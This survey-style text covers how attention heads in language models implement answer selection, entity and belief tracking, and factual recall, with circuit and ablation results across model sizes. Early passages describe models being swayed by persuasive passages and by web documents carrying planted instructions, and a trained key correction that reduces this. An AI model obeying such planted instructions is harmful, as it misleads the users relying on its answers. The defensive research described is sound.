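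That analysis does not rule out the feature in formats where it is possible. It ranked heads by direct effect, so it would miss a feature that works mainly through intermediate heads. A head could also receive different signals in the two formats and do the same thing with them. Sun and colleagues' prompts put the question and the persuasive passage before the options, so an option's own vector can include a judgment of that option. When the options come first, the selection has to enter through the query, as it does for Chinchilla's correct-letter heads. The two findings are consistent if a decision head is a general selector that can respond to a signal in either the query or the key. Its job would then be to copy the selected option, and the model would judge the options elsewhere.

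### Removing and editing the heads

Most of this evidence comes from putting the right signal into a head and seeing the answer return. Fewer experiments test whether a model can do without these heads. Tulchinskii and colleagues set the output of every head with an above-chance QK-score to zero. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell almost to chance, much further than when they removed the same number of random heads. In the instruction-tuned version, and in a 7B Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accuracy still fell substantially, but in some cases no further than with random removal. The researchers suggest that other heads take part in the decision after fine-tuning. Because the test removes all the high-scoring heads at once, even the base model result is evidence only that the model needs the group, not that it needs any particular head.

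In a gentler intervention, Sun and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and trained a small correction to the keys that the decision heads use at the final position. On new questions, the correction raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points across the four models and left at least 95% of the correct answers given without persuasion unchanged. The same training applied to random heads in the same layers had a negligible effect. On the web-document task, a correction of this kind made the models select the manipulated document 29 to 47 percentage points less often, but preserved only 68 to 82% of their choices when no document contained an instruction.

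## Entity tracking in Llama models

When Llama-7B recalls which object is in which box, 40 heads share the final step. In Chinchilla, which is ten times larger, researchers could identify the single head with the largest direct effect on the answer's letter. A claim about a group of heads is different from a claim about one head, and the evidence from still larger models often concerns neither individual heads nor groups of them.

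### The seven-box task

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies entity tracking, the ability to track which things have which properties in a text. Each prompt describes seven boxes with one object in each. For example, a prompt that starts with "The apple is in Box F" ends with "Box F contains the", and the correct next word is "apple". The description puts the object before the box label because an induction head could otherwise copy the answer from an earlier phrase identical to the end of the prompt. Llama-7B gets 66% of these prompts right, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects.

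The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the answer. On 300 prompts, they replaced the activations along one route at a time with those from a prompt that had other objects, labels and questions, then ranked heads by how far the probability of the right object fell. The ranking has no natural cut-off, so they chose to keep 50 heads that act directly on the logits, and 10, 25 and 5 at the earlier steps. They then dropped any of these 90 heads that added less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy when some others in its group were missing. That left 72 of the model's 1,024 heads, in four groups.

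| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | first "F" | its own clause | Structure Reader |
| C | 20 | second "F" | first "F" | Position Detector |
| B | 7 | final "the" | second "F" | Position Transmitter |
| A | 40 | final "the" | "apple" | Value Fetcher |

The heads in group D collect information about the clause "the apple is in Box F" at its last word, the label "F". When "F" appears again in the question, the heads in group C attend to its first mention and retrieve that information. Group B moves the information from the second "F" to the final "the", where it enters the queries of group A. The heads in group A then attend to "apple" and copy it to the output.

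In the lists of heads, four heads belong to more than one group, so the 72 entries cover 67 different heads. Eight of the heads in group C are in layer 8 or earlier. Group D starts in layer 8, so those eight heads cannot receive any of its output.

To test the circuit, Prakash and colleagues mean-ablated every other head and left all the MLP blocks running. The circuit scored 66%, the same as the full model. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each position averaged close to 0%, but outscoring them is weak evidence for the circuit. Naming one of the seven objects at random would score 14%, so the random circuits had evidently lost more than the ability to track boxes.

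### Position rather than name

Group B might pass on the word "apple", the label "F", or something else that leads to the right place. The researchers separated these possibilities by copying head outputs between prompts. The examples here have three boxes for brevity:

- Original prompt: Box X holds a document, Box Y a pot and Box Z a cross. The question is about Box X.
- Source prompt: Box A holds a book, Box B a cup and Box C a computer. The question is about Box C.

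If the copied outputs carry the object, the model should answer "computer". If they carry the object's position, it should answer "cross", the third object in the original prompt. If they carry the box label, it should answer "pot", because the question in the source prompt is about "Box Y", which exists only in the original prompt.

For each group and each hypothesis, Prakash and colleagues used an optimiser to select the heads whose outputs best produced the predicted answer. All 40 heads in group A carry the object. Five of the seven in group B and 14 of the 20 in group C carry the position. None of the three hypotheses fitted group D, so its name is based only on attention patterns.

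"Position" here seems to mean a place in the list of boxes, not a count of words. When the researchers added filler text to the source prompt, the position copied from group B still produced the predicted object 34 to 38% of the time. An extra box at the start of the list lowered this to 25%, and changing "is in Box G" to "is not in Box G" lowered it to 18%. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model numbers the box-object pairings from the start of the text and also encodes the type of each pairing. Even 38% leaves most answers unexplained, and later work on longer lists took up this problem.

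### The circuit after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues ran the 72-head circuit, unchanged, in three versions of Llama-7B that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new data. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. Goat's fine-tuning updated a small set of added weights, while FLoat's updated all of the model's weights.

| Model | Full model | Original circuit | Share kept | Heads in the model's own circuit |
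|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% | 72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% | not traced |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% | 175 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% | 175 |

Arithmetic training improved box tracking by 16 percentage points, and the old circuit captured a little under half the gain. The researchers also traced new circuits in Goat and FLoat. Each roughly contained the old one, with 54 of the 72 original entries reappearing in the same group. Most of the missing entries came from group A, which kept 27 of its 40 heads.

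Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings additional heads into the circuit. The increase from 72 heads to 175 is weak evidence for this, because they started with 200 candidates in the fine-tuned models and 90 in Llama-7B. Goat's circuit also works in the original Llama-7B, where it scores 77%, higher than either the 72-head circuit or the full model. Some of the additional heads could therefore probably contribute to the task before fine-tuning. The circuit's advantage over the full model suggests that other heads in Llama-7B make the right answer less likely, as the Negative Name Movers do in GPT-2 small.

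Another experiment supports the claim that the heads kept their jobs after fine-tuning. The researchers gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model the same prompt and copied head outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and copying the Position Transmitters' outputs also helped substantially. Llama-7B's later layers could use these outputs directly, so fine-tuning had not changed the form of the heads' outputs.

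### A head, a group or an algorithm

The box experiments support three claims to different degrees. The first is about a single head: L21 H3 fetches the object. The second is about a group: 40 heads together fetch it. The third is about an algorithm: Llama-7B finds the object's position and then uses it to fetch the object. This third claim could hold whichever heads carry out the algorithm.

Prakash and colleagues tested the groups by removing them. The full model's accuracy fell from 66% to 19% without group A, 23% without group B, 4% without group C and 58% without group D. The seven Position Transmitters come closest to the small target an auditor would want. But the researchers did not compare these losses with the loss from removing random heads, and they tested no other tasks, so the figures do not show that the groups are necessary or specific in the stricter senses. The circuit alone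 scored 0% without group A and 2% without group B, lower than the full model with the same groups removed. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the full model contains other heads for the task, or backup heads that become active after the removal.

Individual heads have less stable roles. L18 H3 is a Value Fetcher in Llama-7B and FLoat but a Position Transmitter in Goat, where four more of the original Value Fetchers made the same change. Some of these changes may be misclassifications, since only 15 of Goat's 28 Position Transmitters passed the position test. Within Llama-7B, L11 H23 belongs to groups B, C and D. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses this circuit as a reference answer for AI agents that explain circuits. Its list also gives L11 H23 all three roles, so an agent that gave the head only one would be at best partly right.

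In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that different heads can carry out the same algorithm. They used CodeLlama-13B, a larger Llama model trained further on code, and prompts that describe the boxes and then add an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1". They traced one circuit of 106 heads for objects in the description and another of 118 heads for objects added by a "put" instruction. Both circuits have the same four stages. They share a fair number of heads in groups A and B but few in groups C and D.

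The researchers then swapped groups of heads between the circuits. Group D worked best after the swap, even though its two versions shared few heads, so different heads were doing much the same job. Both circuits also passed positions through nearly the same subspace of the residual stream. A list of the heads that track boxes in descriptions would therefore have missed many of the heads that track them after an instruction, although the algorithm had not changed. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, this is still a localization, but its parts are groups of heads at particular token positions.

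### Lookbacks in models of up to 405 billion parameters

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied a harder task in much larger models: Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B. The models answered questions about what characters in short stories believe. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes Bob's bottle contains.

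The proposed mechanism, a lookback, works like a reference number that a clerk writes both on a file and on a slip of paper. The model places one copy of a reference beside some information (the address) and another copy at a later token (the pointer). When the later token needs the information, a query built from the pointer matches a key built from the address, and attention brings the information forward. For the question about Carla's cup, the model does this twice:

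1. The model marks every character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. The researchers call these marks ordering IDs. Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second.
2. In the binding lookback, the token "coffee" holds copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup. The question supplies the same two IDs to the final token. The match retrieves the ID "second drink", but not yet the word.
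3. In the answer lookback, "second drink" becomes the pointer. It matches the ID stored at "coffee", and attention copies the word.

The test of the answer lookback resembles the one with "cross" and "computer". In a second story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the final token's vector from the run on this story into the run on the original. If the vector contains the word itself, the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the pointer "first drink", the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is the wrong answer for both stories. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the answer was "beer" when they copied at layers 34 to 52 and "tea" after layer 56. The model therefore seems to look up the word between layers 52 and 56.

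Similar tests located the earlier steps, finding the characters' and containers' IDs at their tokens in layers 20 to 34 and the combined information at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38. When the story adds that one character can see the other, a third lookback retrieves information about what the observed character did, though the researchers could not determine exactly what information.

#### Layers and token positions, not heads

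These experiments identify layers and tokens rather than individual heads. They replace the whole residual stream at a position, or a subspace of it, which combines the outputs of every head and MLP block up to that point. Another test blocks attention from one sentence to earlier ones, but it does so for all heads at once.

Only one analysis in the study concerns individual heads. For Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues measured how strongly each head's query weights align with the subspace that holds the pointer, and how strongly its value weights align with the subspace that holds the answer. The best-aligned heads were mostly in later layers, as the account predicts. But this evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not patch or remove any of these heads. It remains unknown how many heads perform the answer lookback in Llama-3-70B, or whether removing them would stop it.

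The evidence for the other two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, is coarser. Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on them with whole vectors because subspace tests would have required too much computation. The results matched the same sequence of steps, which supports the algorithm in a model more than 50 times the size of Llama-7B. To be included, a model had to answer more than 80% of the questions correctly both with and without visibility statements, and all three did. Size alone did not determine which models passed, since Qwen2.5-14B did while the larger Gemma 3 27B scored 53% on the easier version.

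Even the subspaces may be specific to the prompts. On BigToM, an existing benchmark of stories about characters' beliefs, Llama-3-70B performed the answer lookback in almost the same layers as on the other stories but encoded the pointer in a significantly different subspace. A monitor that reads the pointer correctly on one set of stories could fail on the other.

### Groups of heads that act as pointers

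Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, supply some of the missing head-level evidence for mid-sized models. Their task describes three boxes and gives an instruction to swap the contents of two. They used path patching and pruning to find circuits of 38 to 83 heads in two Gemma and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of 40 heads scored 84%, compared with 99% for the full model and 38% for random circuits of the same size.

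To find the pointer, Oh and Demberg copied attention patterns from a prompt in which the answer stood at a different place in the list. They copied only the patterns, so no information about the objects themselves was transferred. In Gemma 2 9B, copying group B's patterns raised the logit of the object at that place by 6.79. In a control where the objects changed but the place did not, the logit of the other prompt's object rose by only 0.26. Group B had a similar role in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Llama 3.2 3B.

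The mechanism that directs the heads' attention differs between models. In Gemma 2 9B, shifting either the queries or the keys of group B towards another box's ID redirected attention. Shifting both together largely cancelled the effect, as expected if attention depends on a match between pointer and address. In the Llama models, changing the keys had much more effect than changing the queries, which did little. Corresponding groups in different model families may therefore have different QK circuits.

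*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines retrieval heads as heads whose queries and keys represent an abstract variable and whose values represent the token that belongs to it. Such heads would suit the answer lookback. A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), reports that, in transformers trained from scratch, the diversity of the training data, not the architecture, determined whether a mechanism based on binding IDs appeared.

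### Longer lists and removed objects

A pointer to a position works well for two drinks but less well for a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found three ways of retrieving an entity. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a model could look for:

- the person in the second pair (positional);
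- the person paired with "pie" (lexical);
- "Ann", through a pointer that already identifies her (reflexive).

The reflexive route is useful because the vector at "Ann", which comes before "pie", cannot contain what she loves. An earlier step has to identify which person is the answer.

With 20 pairs, the positional route dominated at the start and end of the list. In the middle it became imprecise and often led to neighbouring pairs, and the other two routes compensated. For Gemma 2 2B, a formula combining all three routes predicted the effects of patching with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, while exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than a uniform guess. This probably explains part of the weak result in Llama-7B, where the list had seven boxes. It also means "Position Transmitter" may describe only part of what those heads pass on. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the whole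 residual stream at the final token, so they cannot tell whether the three routes use the same heads.

No one has yet explained, at the level of individual heads, how these models handle the removal of an object from a box. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks the removed object with a kind of tag, which later makes the model less likely to name that object, whichever box the question concerns. The tag should therefore cause errors when the text removes an object from a box that never held it. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat is still in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag at the object's token, in the best single layer, corrected 66% and 59% of those errors, respectively. The researchers could not trace the tag's effect to a circuit, and they judged that path patching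 would take too much compute on the 70B model.

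## Factual recall in models of one billion parameters and more

To complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model has to get "Italy" from its weights, because the prompt does not contain it. When a model tracks boxes or picks an answer option, it moves information already in the prompt. Factual recall therefore raises the question of how much the heads and the MLP blocks each contribute, which mostly did not come up in those earlier tasks.

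Researchers divide such a fact into a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (is in the country of) and an attribute (Italy). The model computes its vectors at "Colosseum" before it processes the relation, when nothing in the prompt yet indicates whether the missing attribute is the building's country, city or age.

### From the subject to the last token

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 1,200 heads in 48 layers, and ran the model three times on each of 1,000 factual statements:

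1. In the first run they stored the model's activations on the normal prompt.
2. In the second they added random noise to the subject's token embeddings, which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. In the third they kept the noise but restored stored activations at one place, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered.

Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the subject's last token, restoring the original MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring attention outputs had a larger effect at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the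 result to the prompt's last token.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined how the information gets there. They used attention knockout, which prevents one position from attending to another over a range of layers. In GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, blocking the last token's attention to the subject cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the relation cut it by 35 to 45%, and this effect came in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues describe three steps:

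1. Early MLP blocks enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many properties of the subject. Cancelling ten layers of their updates removed about 88% of the subject-related words that the researchers could read from this vector in GPT-2 XL. Cancelling attention updates removed less than 30%.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Heads in the upper layers extract the attribute from the subject's vector. For 68.2% of the prompts, at least one layer's attention output favoured the model's answer over every other token. The figure for MLP blocks was 31.3%.

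Heads also seem to store some facts themselves. In 30.2% of these extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose OV matrix maps the subject directly to the attribute. They checked this with the subject's plain token embeddings, which only approximates what a head does with an enriched vector. The mappings in GPT-2 XL involved 150 heads, some with hundreds of facts each.

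### Subject, relation and mixed heads

According to Geva and colleagues, the relation guides the heads to the one attribute needed to complete the prompt. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that many heads are much less selective. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, using about a hundred handwritten prompts that covered ten relations.

Chughtai and colleagues split each head's direct effect on the logits by the positions it attends to. The part that comes from the subject tokens is

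$$\Delta_{subject} = c\, W_U W_O W_V \sum_{j \in subject} A_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $c$ is the normalising factor, held fixed, and $x_j$ is the vector the head reads at position $j$. The part from the relation tokens has the same form. The researchers averaged both parts over all prompts with the same relation. If a head's contribution to the right answer came more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation, they classed it as a subject head. They classed the reverse case as a relation head and the rest as mixed heads. They acknowledge that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

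| Component | Attends mainly to | What it adds for the Colosseum prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | properties of the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | many countries, with no preference for Italy |
| Mixed heads | both | "Italy" in particular, along with other countries |
| MLP blocks at the last token | (no attention) | many countries, with no preference for Italy |

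To test whether relation heads depend on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one athlete and patched them into a prompt about another. On average, this did not make the model worse at naming the second athlete's sport. The summed output of the MLP blocks did not depend on the subject either. When the prompt asked for the Eiffel Tower's country, it favoured "Niger" and the first part of "Burkina Faso".

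### Adding up the Colosseum's country

The table shows how the sum works for two of the mixed heads, giving their contributions to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt.

| Head and source | "Italy" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| L23 H22, from the subject | 0.960 | 0.722 |
| L23 H22, from the relation | 0.304 | 0.220 |
| L26 H8, from the subject | 0.963 | 1.110 |
| L26 H8, from the relation | 0.109 | 0.095 |
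| Both heads, all tokens | 2.329 | 2.144 |

L26 H8 alone would favour "Rome", which is true of the Colosseum but the wrong answer here. Adding L23 H22 puts "Italy" slightly ahead. The relation heads and MLP blocks should widen this lead, because they raise countries more than cities.

An example with invented numbers shows why neither source of information is enough alone. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads and MLP blocks add 1.5 to the score of every country. The totals are 3.5 for "Italy", 2 for "Rome" and 1.5 for "Albania". "Italy" would tie with "Rome" using only the subject heads and with "Albania" using only the other components, but it has the highest total. In Pythia-2.8b's real output for this prompt, "Italy" also came first, but "Albania" came second and "Rome" third.

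Chughtai and colleagues call this mechanism additive, which they define as having several components that each raise the right answer's score independently and have meaningfully different outputs. Two identical heads that both raised the score of "Italy" would make the model more confident, but they would be redundant rather than additive.

### Heads that extract irrelevant attributes

Subject heads often respond to the subject regardless of what the prompt asks. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some still significantly promote "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. They found a few exceptions, such as L17 H2, which attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city.

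Some heads promote wrong words because their speciality does not quite match the task. L21 H9 is a subject head for sports, but when the researchers applied its OV circuit to the Colosseum's vector, the top word was "fight". Over 10,000 other factual prompts, the words it raised most included "beer", "stock" and "gun" as well as "tennis". L18 H25 is among the ten most important mixed heads for sports and countries, but it seems to specialise in transport and consumables. For Michael Jordan's sport, it raises "skating" more than "basketball". The researchers suggest that it contributes because words such as "golf" and "track" belong both to sports and to the head's own speciality.

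Mixed heads can also fail on particular subjects. L26 H8 adds about 2 to the logits of "French" and "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower. For the Taj Mahal, the word it raises most is again "Paris", although by only 0.2, and more than 22,000 tokens rank above "India". The model can still answer correctly, because a wrong word that only one component raises is unlikely to have the highest total logit. But a few prompts on which a head helps are not enough to describe it reliably.

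### Removing each class in Pythia-2.8b

Among the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. These shares leave out several components that suppress the answer.

Chughtai and colleagues then removed each class's direct contribution to the logits, leaving its influence on later components intact to avoid self-repair. The table gives the resulting rise in loss on the right answer for four of the eight relations they report.

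| Relation | Original loss | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLP blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

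For countries, removing the relation heads raised the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of the right answer from about 60% to under 2%. These heads do not distinguish Italy from Spain, but removing them makes countries as a class less likely relative to all other words. Measuring only the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" would miss most of this effect. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the indirect-object study, which compared "Mary" with "John" and so left out how GPT-2 small determines that the next word should be a name.

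The experiment removed whole classes of heads and didn't compare them with random heads, so it doesn't show that any individual head is necessary. The importance of a class also varies greatly between relations. Subject heads hardly matter for sports, and relation heads hardly matter for macronutrients.

### Recall in Pythia-6.9b, Llama-2 and Qwen

Chughtai and colleagues also found all three classes of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, using facts about sports and countries. In Pythia-6.9b, however, relation heads often favoured the right answer. One of these, L26 H6, attended only to the relation, yet raised the scores for "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. The researchers suspected that earlier heads had already copied facts about the athlete to the relation tokens. When they stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, L26 H6 produced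 much the same list of sports for every athlete.

L26 H6 would still count as a relation head, because the definition depends on where a head reads information, not on where that information originated. The label still applies at 6.9 billion parameters, but the description "ignores the subject", which fit at 2.8 billion, no longer does. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits.

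Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the MLP blocks a larger role. They propose that heads carry the subject to the last token, and an MLP block then turns it into the answer. For "The capital of France is", the heads bring "France" and the MLP block pushes the residual stream from "France" towards "Paris". They developed this account mainly on GPT-2 small, then tested it on larger models, including Llama-2-7B and its chat version. Of the 1,024 heads in each Llama model, L19 H8 and L21 H15 were among those that moved the country's name, and the MLP blocks in layers 19 and 22 did most of the conversion.

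Lv and colleagues' evidence for the conversion is that part of each block's output points from the country towards the capital. They measured this direction only within the plane defined by the two words, so the measurement gives little information about the size of the effect. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, one such block pushed from "England" mainly towards "not", a safe continuation, and hardly towards "London".

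The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Lv and colleagues found that one of the main heads in GPT-2 small also maps countries to capitals in its own OV circuit, so heads can do part of the conversion. An MLP block that shifts the residual stream from countries to capitals in general would also resemble the blocks in Pythia-2.8b, which raised the scores of capitals without favouring the right one.

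How models divide factual recall between attention and MLP layers also depends on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models and presented four of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in detail. GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B relied on early MLP blocks at the subject's last token, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more, although two of the tests gave conflicting results. Restoring early attention outputs in the Qwen models had a large effect, but cutting attention out of the restored run changed little. A third test, which set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, indicated that attention was important. These tests treated a layer's attention as one unit, so they do not show how many heads are responsible.

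### Stored facts against the prompt

Some studies separate heads more sharply by making the prompt contradict what the model has learned. If a prompt contains "The capital of France is Rome" and then asks for the capital, the model can answer "Paris" from its weights or "Rome" from the prompt. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found memory heads that favour the learned answer and context heads that favour the prompt's answer, mostly in the later layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

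They then used path patching to find and remove the heads that worked against a chosen source of answers in eight models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, the largest being Llama-2-13B and Pythia-12B. On average across the eight, removing context heads raised the share of answers from stored knowledge from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. This is the largest-scale removal evidence for recall heads discussed here. It shows that groups of heads can affect which of two available answers the model gives, but not that the model needs them to recall a fact when nothing contradicts it.

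A single head can strongly influence whether a model gives the answer it memorized or the one in the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), turning down one memory head switched more than 80% of predictions to the prompt's answer. The researchers tuned the scaling factor on separate examples for the strongest effect, so the test measures how far the head can steer the model, not how much the model normally depends on it.

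Later work questions whether these roles are stable. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) covered six model architectures and 11 datasets, and found that the same component can support both stored and contextual knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises the results as showing that memory heads and context heads can exchange roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, and that the effects of several interventions are not necessarily additive. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) criticises Jin and colleagues for examining each head in isolation, which ignores interactions between heads.

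The distinction between heads that recall stored facts and heads that copy from the prompt has stronger support than more specific labels. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that, in Mistral-7B, masking heads that copy from the prompt severely damaged answers that had to come from the text but had little effect on answers from stored knowledge. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) also found different circuits for answering from the text and answering from stored knowledge.

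Several groups of heads may be involved in using the prompt. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) separates heads that retrieve a useful answer from heads through which irrelevant text interferes. When the text contained the answer, masking only the retrieval heads lowered the right answer's logit by 0.49 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 in Mistral-7B and 0.37 in Qwen2.5-7B. Masking only the intrusion heads lowered it by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.23, so the two groups were much less distinct in Qwen. None of the top twenty intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B were among the 36 "entrainment heads" that *Llama See, Llama Do* had linked to distraction by the prompt in the same model, although the two papers studied closely related behaviour.

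Attention heads may not fully explain why a model fails to use context that conflicts with its stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes this failure partly to copying heads that lose the information from the context and partly to MLP blocks that overwrite it with stored knowledge.

### Distributed recall or several localized parts

Contributions add up in every transformer, whether it recalls a fact with one head or a thousand, so additivity alone does not favour either reading. The choice between them depends on whether the individual contributions have distinct, stable roles.

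Classes of attention heads largely keep identifiable jobs in Pythia-2.8b. Subject heads and relation heads produce different kinds of words, and removing the direct output of any class makes recall worse. This fits Bechtel's description of complex localization. It differs from attention superposition, which Chughtai and colleagues originally hoped to find in factual recall, because many of these heads have a readable output of their own.

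The evidence for this reading weakens as models grow. In Pythia-6.9b the classes are still recognisable, but the relation heads no longer ignore the subject, and the researchers did not report removing the heads. Llama-2-7B has named heads that move the subject, but there is no comparable test of subject and relation heads. The removal experiments in models of up to 13 billion parameters concern conflicts with the prompt.

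The evidence on individual facts better fits the view that recall is distributed across many heads. The 150 heads with stored mappings in GPT-2 XL suggest that facts are widely scattered, and many of the heads in Pythia-2.8b serve several unrelated categories. In work centred on GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues tried to trace what directs the heads that move the subject and found scattered heads with minimal individual effects. How scattered the heads are may depend on the kind of fact. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a relation's specificity, estimated from its range of possible answers, predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads.

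Single heads are poor targets for removing one fact from a model. Head L23 H22 in Pythia-2.8b pushes the model towards "Italy" for the Colosseum, "France" for the Eiffel Tower and "India" for the Taj Mahal. Switching it off would weaken all three answers, and L26 H8 and other components would still push towards "Italy" for the Colosseum.

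## The same task compared across model sizes and attention designs

The studies described so far differ in model, task and method. A circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads and one in Llama-7B has 72, but any of the three could explain the difference. A cleaner comparison changes only the model. Every model has to be able to do the task, so most such comparisons use simple ones.

### Four tasks in the Pythia models

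The Pythia models suit such a comparison because they share their training data, and because EleutherAI, the group that trained them, released 154 snapshots (checkpoints) of each from the course of training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, gave them four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI), as in GPT-2 small;
- greater-than: complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32;
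- gendered pronouns: continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" and not "she";
- subject-verb agreement: continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is".

The researchers measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but searched for circuits only in those from 70 million to 2.8 billion. They left out the 6.9B and 12B models because the search would have taken too much compute, so their conclusions about circuits cover only models much smaller than Llama-7B. By the end of training, every model except the smallest performed about equally well on each task. The comparison therefore can't show how circuits change when a larger model solves a task that a smaller one cannot.

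### Scoring every connection with gradients

Path patching needs separate runs for each connection, which is too slow for dozens of checkpoints of several models. Tigges and colleagues used a faster approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). An edge is the connection from one component's output to a later component's input. For each edge, the method estimates how much the loss would change if the edge carried the signal from a corrupted prompt:

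$$s_{u \to v} = (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \bar{g}_v$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the normal and corrupted prompts, and $\bar{g}_v$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the receiver's input. The slope at one point can be misleading if the loss is flat there and steep nearby, so integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two prompts.

In an invented example, the sender's output is a single number that rises from 1 at the normal prompt to 3 at the corrupted prompt. The slope is 0.1 at the normal prompt, 0.6 halfway and 0.8 at the corrupted prompt. The first slope alone gives an estimated change of 0.2, while the average slope of 0.5 gives 1.0. Scoring all the edges at once takes a fixed number of passes through the model, whatever its size.

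Tigges and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They measured a circuit's size by the number of heads and MLP blocks in it.

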